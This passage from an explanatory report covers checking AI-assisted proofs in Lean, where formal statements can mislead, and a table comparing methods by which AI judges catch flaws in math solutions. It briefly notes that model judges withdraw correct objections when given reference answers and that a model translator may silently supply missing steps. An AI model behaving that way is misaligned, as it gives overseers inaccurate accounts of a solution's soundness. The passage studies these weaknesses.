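Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contained no hidden assumptions. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems rely on and found no errors.

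None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Lean's kernel could check every step of a proof it could never have found, so a checker can be far less capable than the author if the author writes in a formal language.

### What a formal proof leaves open

Someone still has to check whether the formal statement means what it should. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero, and 3 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers. A translator who copies a problem symbol by symbol can therefore prove a different theorem. The risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis, because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) gave a formal statement long before there was a proof. A judge that grades thousands of new problems would probably need a model to translate each one.

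A formal proof also does not guarantee that an explanation in ordinary language is correct or complete. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page second draft rests on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The theorem is certain, but this account of it is still incomplete, as the draft states. The Lean proof would still compile if a less careful text had the same gaps and did not mention them.

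A formal proof of the final answer therefore gives a judge a very reliable reference answer. It could show that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000, but a solution that checked only three cases would still be incomplete. The proof might even make the judge more lenient about the steps, since other reference answers have made judges more likely to withdraw correct objections.

To check the written steps, someone has to translate each one as written into a formal language. If a model does the translation, it may silently supply a missing step, just as a judge might. When a translation fails, the fault may lie with either the translator or the solution. People could compare the two versions, but this takes time and requires them to know the formal language.

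### Which flaws each method can catch

The table applies the four main approaches to different kinds of flaws in solutions with correct answers. Most entries are inferences from how the methods work, because few of the studies report results for such solutions. The last column assumes that a translator formalizes every written step faithfully.

| Flaw | Naming error types | Premise links | Consequences | Formal checking |
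|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Likely, if the prompt names it | Likely, since the judge checks each calculation alone | Unlikely, if the solver can correct it | Yes |
| Missing step | Often, in moral reasoning | Likely, if the remaining premises are too weak | Only if the gap hides the method | Yes, unless Lean can prove the step |
| Fact missing from the question | Likely, if the prompt names it | Likely | Unlikely, if the method still works | Yes |
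| Circular argument | Likely, if the prompt names it | Likely | Likely, if there is no method to reuse | Yes |
| True rule inferred from a few cases | Likely, if the prompt names it | Likely | No | Yes |
| Steps in the wrong order | Unreliable, even with an example | Likely, since a step lacks earlier support | Unlikely | Yes |

Since the methods miss different flaws, combining them may help. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* offers a little evidence of this. A simple statistical model classified solutions as correct or incorrect with 66.7% accuracy using Qwen3-235B's judge ratings, 72.7% using its consequence scores, and 79.7% using both. With GPT-OSS-20B, however, adding the judge ratings to the consequence scores made no difference.
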